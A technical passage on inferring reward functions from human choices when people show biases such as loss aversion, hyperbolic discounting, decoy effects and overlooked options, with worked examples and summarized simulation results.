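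Diminishing sensitivity makes v convex for losses. Suppose a person accepts an option with an unknown negative reward x instead of getting nothing. With v(x) in place of x, the log-likelihood of this choice is log σ(v(x)).

| x | v(x) | Probability of accepting | Second derivative of the log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −2.25 | 9.5% | −0.12 |
| −2 | −4.14 | 1.6% | +0.06 |
| −10 | −17.07 | 0.000004% | +0.018 |

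The log-likelihood is concave near −1 and convex near −10. If P is the predicted probability of accepting the loss, the second derivative is (1 − P)(v″ − P·v′²), so the log-likelihood is convex wherever P is below v″/v′². This threshold is about 6% for a loss of 1 and 0.8% for a loss of 10. As in the lapse model, the log-likelihood loses concavity only when the answer is surprising. For gains, where v is concave, this happens when a person turns an option down.

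Loss aversion is enough to break log-concavity even without diminishing sensitivity (that is, with an exponent of 1). If a person turns down an option of unknown reward θ and gets nothing, the slope of the log-likelihood rises from −1.125 just below θ = 0 to −0.5 just above it, but the slope of a concave function never increases.

If every answer depends on θ through the same value v(θ), these failures create no extra peaks, because the log-likelihood is concave in v and replacing v with θ only stretches the axis. Separate peaks can appear when one answer involves several unknown losses. Suppose losing a bag would cost a traveler θ and missing a train would cost 10 − θ. The traveler chooses an even chance of one mishap or the other over a sure loss of 5. Without prospect theory's distortion of probabilities, the likelihood of this choice is 0.68 at θ = 0 and θ = 10, but 0.50 at θ = 5. The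 likelihood is higher at both ends because the choice suggests that one mishap is much worse than the other but doesn't show which.

A learner that ignores reference points gets a log-concave likelihood, but the reward it infers depends on how the questions are worded. For example, if two shops' prices differ by one unit, people choose the cheaper shop with probability σ(1), or 73%, when they see the difference as a discount, and σ(2.25), or 90%, when they see it as a surcharge. The learner infers a price weight of 1 in the first case and 2.25 in the second. Which weight is correct depends on whether losses really hurt people more or only influence them more while they are choosing, and choice data alone don't show which is true.

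### Myopia and hyperbolic discounting

When a person compares two complete trajectories, the learner can see when every reward arrives. If the person multiplies a reward after t steps by a weight D(t), the value of a trajectory is θ·Σ D(t)φ_t, where φ_t is the list of features at step t. The value is linear in θ, so the likelihood is log-concave for any known D. Ordinary discounting uses D(t) = γ^t, and a myopic person has a small γ. Hyperbolic discounting, with D(t) = 1/(1 + kt), falls steeply at first and then levels off.

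If the learner estimates θ and the discounting together, the likelihood is no longer log-concave in general, because it depends on their product. For example, when a person takes a reward of 1 now instead of θ after five steps, the likelihood of that choice depends on θ multiplied by five steps of discounting.

| θ | γ | Present value of θ | Probability of taking 1 now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.31 | 67% |
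| 5.25 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 44% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 62% |

The middle row is halfway between the other two but explains the choice worse than either. The person may be impatient or may not care much about the later reward, but the average of these two explanations describes someone who would probably wait.

If the only unknown in the discounting is a single factor γ, the learner can fit θ separately for each γ on a grid, as with an unknown spread of weights. The learner can also give every feature a separate weight at every delay. The likelihood is log-concave in these weights, and the learner can read the discount curve from them. This method needs more data because it doesn't assume that all features share one curve.

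Separate weights can also reveal hyperbolic discounting. With k = 1, a reward of 5 now is worth more than a reward of 8 one step later, since 8/2 is 4. If both rewards are ten steps further away, the later one is worth more, at 0.67 compared with 0.45. Under ordinary discounting, the extra delay shrinks both values by the same factor, so no γ can reproduce the reversal.

Knox and colleagues point out that the summed-reward model contains no discount factor when each segment has only one step. Under that model, one-step comparisons therefore give no information about discounting, and the learner has to assume a discount factor for later planning. Regret, however, depends on the discount factor even in one-step segments. Language-model training typically uses one-step comparisons, treating each whole response as a single step.

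Assuming the wrong discount curve biases the inferred reward, even though the likelihood stays log-concave. In the earlier example, a myopic person's reward of 5 was estimated as 2.77.

### Decoys and cycles

The other available options can change how a person compares A with B. In the decoy effect, adding an option C that is clearly worse than A, but not clearly worse than B, makes people choose A more often. The marketing researchers Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto described the effect in 1982. Dandekar and colleagues mention decoys among the biases that can affect preferences, but their experiment did not test for them.

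No random utility model can produce a decoy effect, whatever its noise distribution. A is chosen from three options only when it has higher utility than both B and C, and in each of those cases it would also be chosen over B alone. Adding C therefore cannot raise A's share.

Suppose people split evenly between A and B, but choose A, B and C 60%, 38% and 2% of the time when all three are available. If each menu appears equally often, the best-fitting Boltzmann model gives A a reward 0.22 higher than B's. It predicts that people offered only A and B choose A 56% of the time, when they actually do so 50% of the time. The inferred difference also depends on how often the designer includes the decoy, C. It would be 0 if C never appeared and 0.46 if C always did.

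A simple extension fits these choices exactly. Let ψ be 1 for an option that is clearly better than another option on the menu and 0 otherwise, and give each option the value θ·φ + βψ. These values are linear in θ and β, so the Boltzmann likelihood is jointly log-concave in them. In the example, A and B have equal rewards and β = 0.46. The learner needs menus both with and without the decoy to separate β from the reward of A.

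Cycles allow a similar extension. Take the earlier two-thirds cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, and add a term that depends on the pair, so that the log-odds of preferring i to j are

r_i − r_j + βκ(i, j),

where κ is 1 for the pairs (A, B), (B, C) and (C, A), and −1 when the order is reversed. This model reproduces the data exactly, with equal rewards and β = ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Its log-odds are linear in the rewards and β, so it is log-concave, and with the sum of the rewards fixed it has a unique best fit.

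Log-concavity and the existence of a reward that explains the choices therefore do not imply each other. The cycle model is log-concave, although no reward explains the choices. Someone who follows the Bradley–Terry model except for occasional lapses has a reward behind their choices, but the correct likelihood for those choices is not log-concave.

These extensions also make the reward harder to interpret. In the decoy example, the designer decided that θ·φ represents what people want and that βψ is a distortion, but the likelihood would be the same if people really enjoyed choosing the obvious winner. Adding pair features can describe more of the data, but if each pair has its own parameter, the model fits any set of choice probabilities and cannot predict choices for pairs that nobody has compared.

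### Options that people never considered

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) studies learners that are wrong about which options a person chose from. In its example, a shopper buys an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging without noticing a larger, cheaper pack. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

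The Boltzmann likelihood is log-concave even if the learner is wrong about which options a person considered, but the inferred reward can then have the wrong sign. Suppose a shopper who sees both packs picks the cheaper one with probability σ(2), or 88%, but notices it only half the time. The shopper then buys the cheaper pack 44% of the time, and a learner that assumes the shopper always sees both packs infers a weight of −0.24 on cheapness instead of 2.

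The learner can model the shopper's attention, but the likelihood is then no longer log-concave. If the shopper notices the cheaper pack half the time, the probability of buying the expensive one is ½ + ½σ(−θ). Like a lapse likelihood, this cannot be log-concave because it varies with θ but never falls below one half.

Freedman and colleagues simulated learners that were wrong about which paths a person could choose from, using four 20 × 20 gridworlds that contained lava. A simulated person demonstrated the best option in their own set of paths, and the learner interpreted it using a different set. The table gives the mean loss in true reward compared with a learner that knew the person's set. In the table, "best path" means the best one in either set.

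| Was the best path available to the person? | Learner's assumed set | Mean loss |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Too small | 0.04 |
| Yes | Too large | −0.04 |
| Yes | Partly overlapping | −0.001 |
| No | Too large | 0.23 |
| No | Partly overlapping | 2.06 |

The median loss was zero in every row, so most errors did not change the learner's plan. The large mean in the last row comes from a few very bad cases, with losses of up to 24.7. In those cases, the person's path can be the worst one in the learner's set, but the learner treats it as the person's favorite and updates toward the opposite of the true reward.

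The first two rows cancel exactly because swapping the two sets turns a loss into an equal gain if the person would demonstrate the same path from either set. Freedman and colleagues prove that the expected loss is zero when both orders are equally likely. Designers can't count on this cancellation in practice, because their mistakes may all be in the same direction. For example, they may always assume that people consider every possible path.

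In another gridworld, the simulated person considered only paths that ended at the square marked "goal", although a path that stayed away from that square would have avoided the lava. The learner treated the safer path as one the person had rejected, which led to a loss of 0.67.

### The cost of assuming Boltzmann choice

Designers often use Boltzmann choice as the default model when they don't know which bias people have. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) tested this default on simulated people with known biases, including myopia, hyperbolic discounting, optimism and a version of prospect theory. Each bias was made by changing one part of a perfect planner's calculation. The results show how such biases would affect inference, but they don't measure how common the biases are in real people.

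Each posterior's score was its log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the true reward. Assuming Boltzmann choice for a person with a different bias could give a higher loss than ignoring the behavior and keeping the prior.

Suppose a distant reward is worth either 0 or 4, with equal prior probability, and a myopic person always takes a nearby reward of 1. Their choice gives no information about the distant reward, so the log loss should stay at 0.69. A Boltzmann learner that doesn't account for the myopia assigns a low probability to this choice if the distant reward is worth 4, so it lowers the probability of that value to 6%. Its log loss is 2.80 if the distant reward is worth 4 and 0.06 if it is worth 0, an average of 1.43. The likelihood is log-concave, yet more choices of the same kind only make the learner more confident that the distant reward is worth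 0.

A learner with a rough model of the person's bias often did better than one that assumed Boltzmann choice. In many cases, the learner only needed the right type of bias, even if it had the strength wrong. When the simulated person looked only a fixed number of steps ahead, a learner that instead assumed heavy discounting also beat the Boltzmann learner.

Biased behavior can be more informative than perfect planning if the learner has the correct model of that behavior. In a simulated driving task with four possible rewards, the prior had a log loss of 1.39. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead behaved much the same way under all four rewards, so watching them lowered the loss only to 1.38. Drivers who planned three steps ahead swerved off the road to overtake if their reward gave enough weight to speed, so watching them lowered the loss to 0.69.

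Chan and colleagues could use these models without log-concavity because their environments were small. In one set of tests, the reward had three unknown parameters with four possible values each, so the learner could check all 64 combinations instead of searching for a peak. With 20 unknown parameters, there would be about a trillion combinations. An accurate model with several peaks is therefore practical for a few parameters, but larger problems need either a log-concave model or a search that may stop at the wrong peak.

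The table compares the behaviors in this section. The third column is about a model that includes the behavior, and the last column describes what happens when the learner's model leaves it out.

| Behavior | Evidence | Log-concave if modeled? | Bias if ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging segments by regret | 1,812 answers from 50 people; loss of 0.57, against 0.62 for summed reward | Not in general; yes for complete deterministic trajectories with the same start | Learner infers advantages, which can fail in a new environment |
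| Judging by what the machine will do next | 138 people; small effect of a video | Yes, if the expected policy is known and fixed | Values reflect the wrong future behavior |
| Loss aversion and diminishing sensitivity | 25 students; replication with 4,098 people | No | Weights depend on whether people see a gain or a loss |
| Myopic or hyperbolic discounting | Simulated | Yes if the discounting is known; not in general if estimated with θ | Usually understates later rewards |
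| Decoy effect | Marketing experiments since 1982 | Yes, with linear context features | Rewards depend on how often the decoy appears |
| Preference cycle | Invented example | Yes, with linear pair features | Rewards hide the cycle |
| Overlooked options | Simulated | Yes for a known set of options; no if attention varies unseen | Can reverse a preference |
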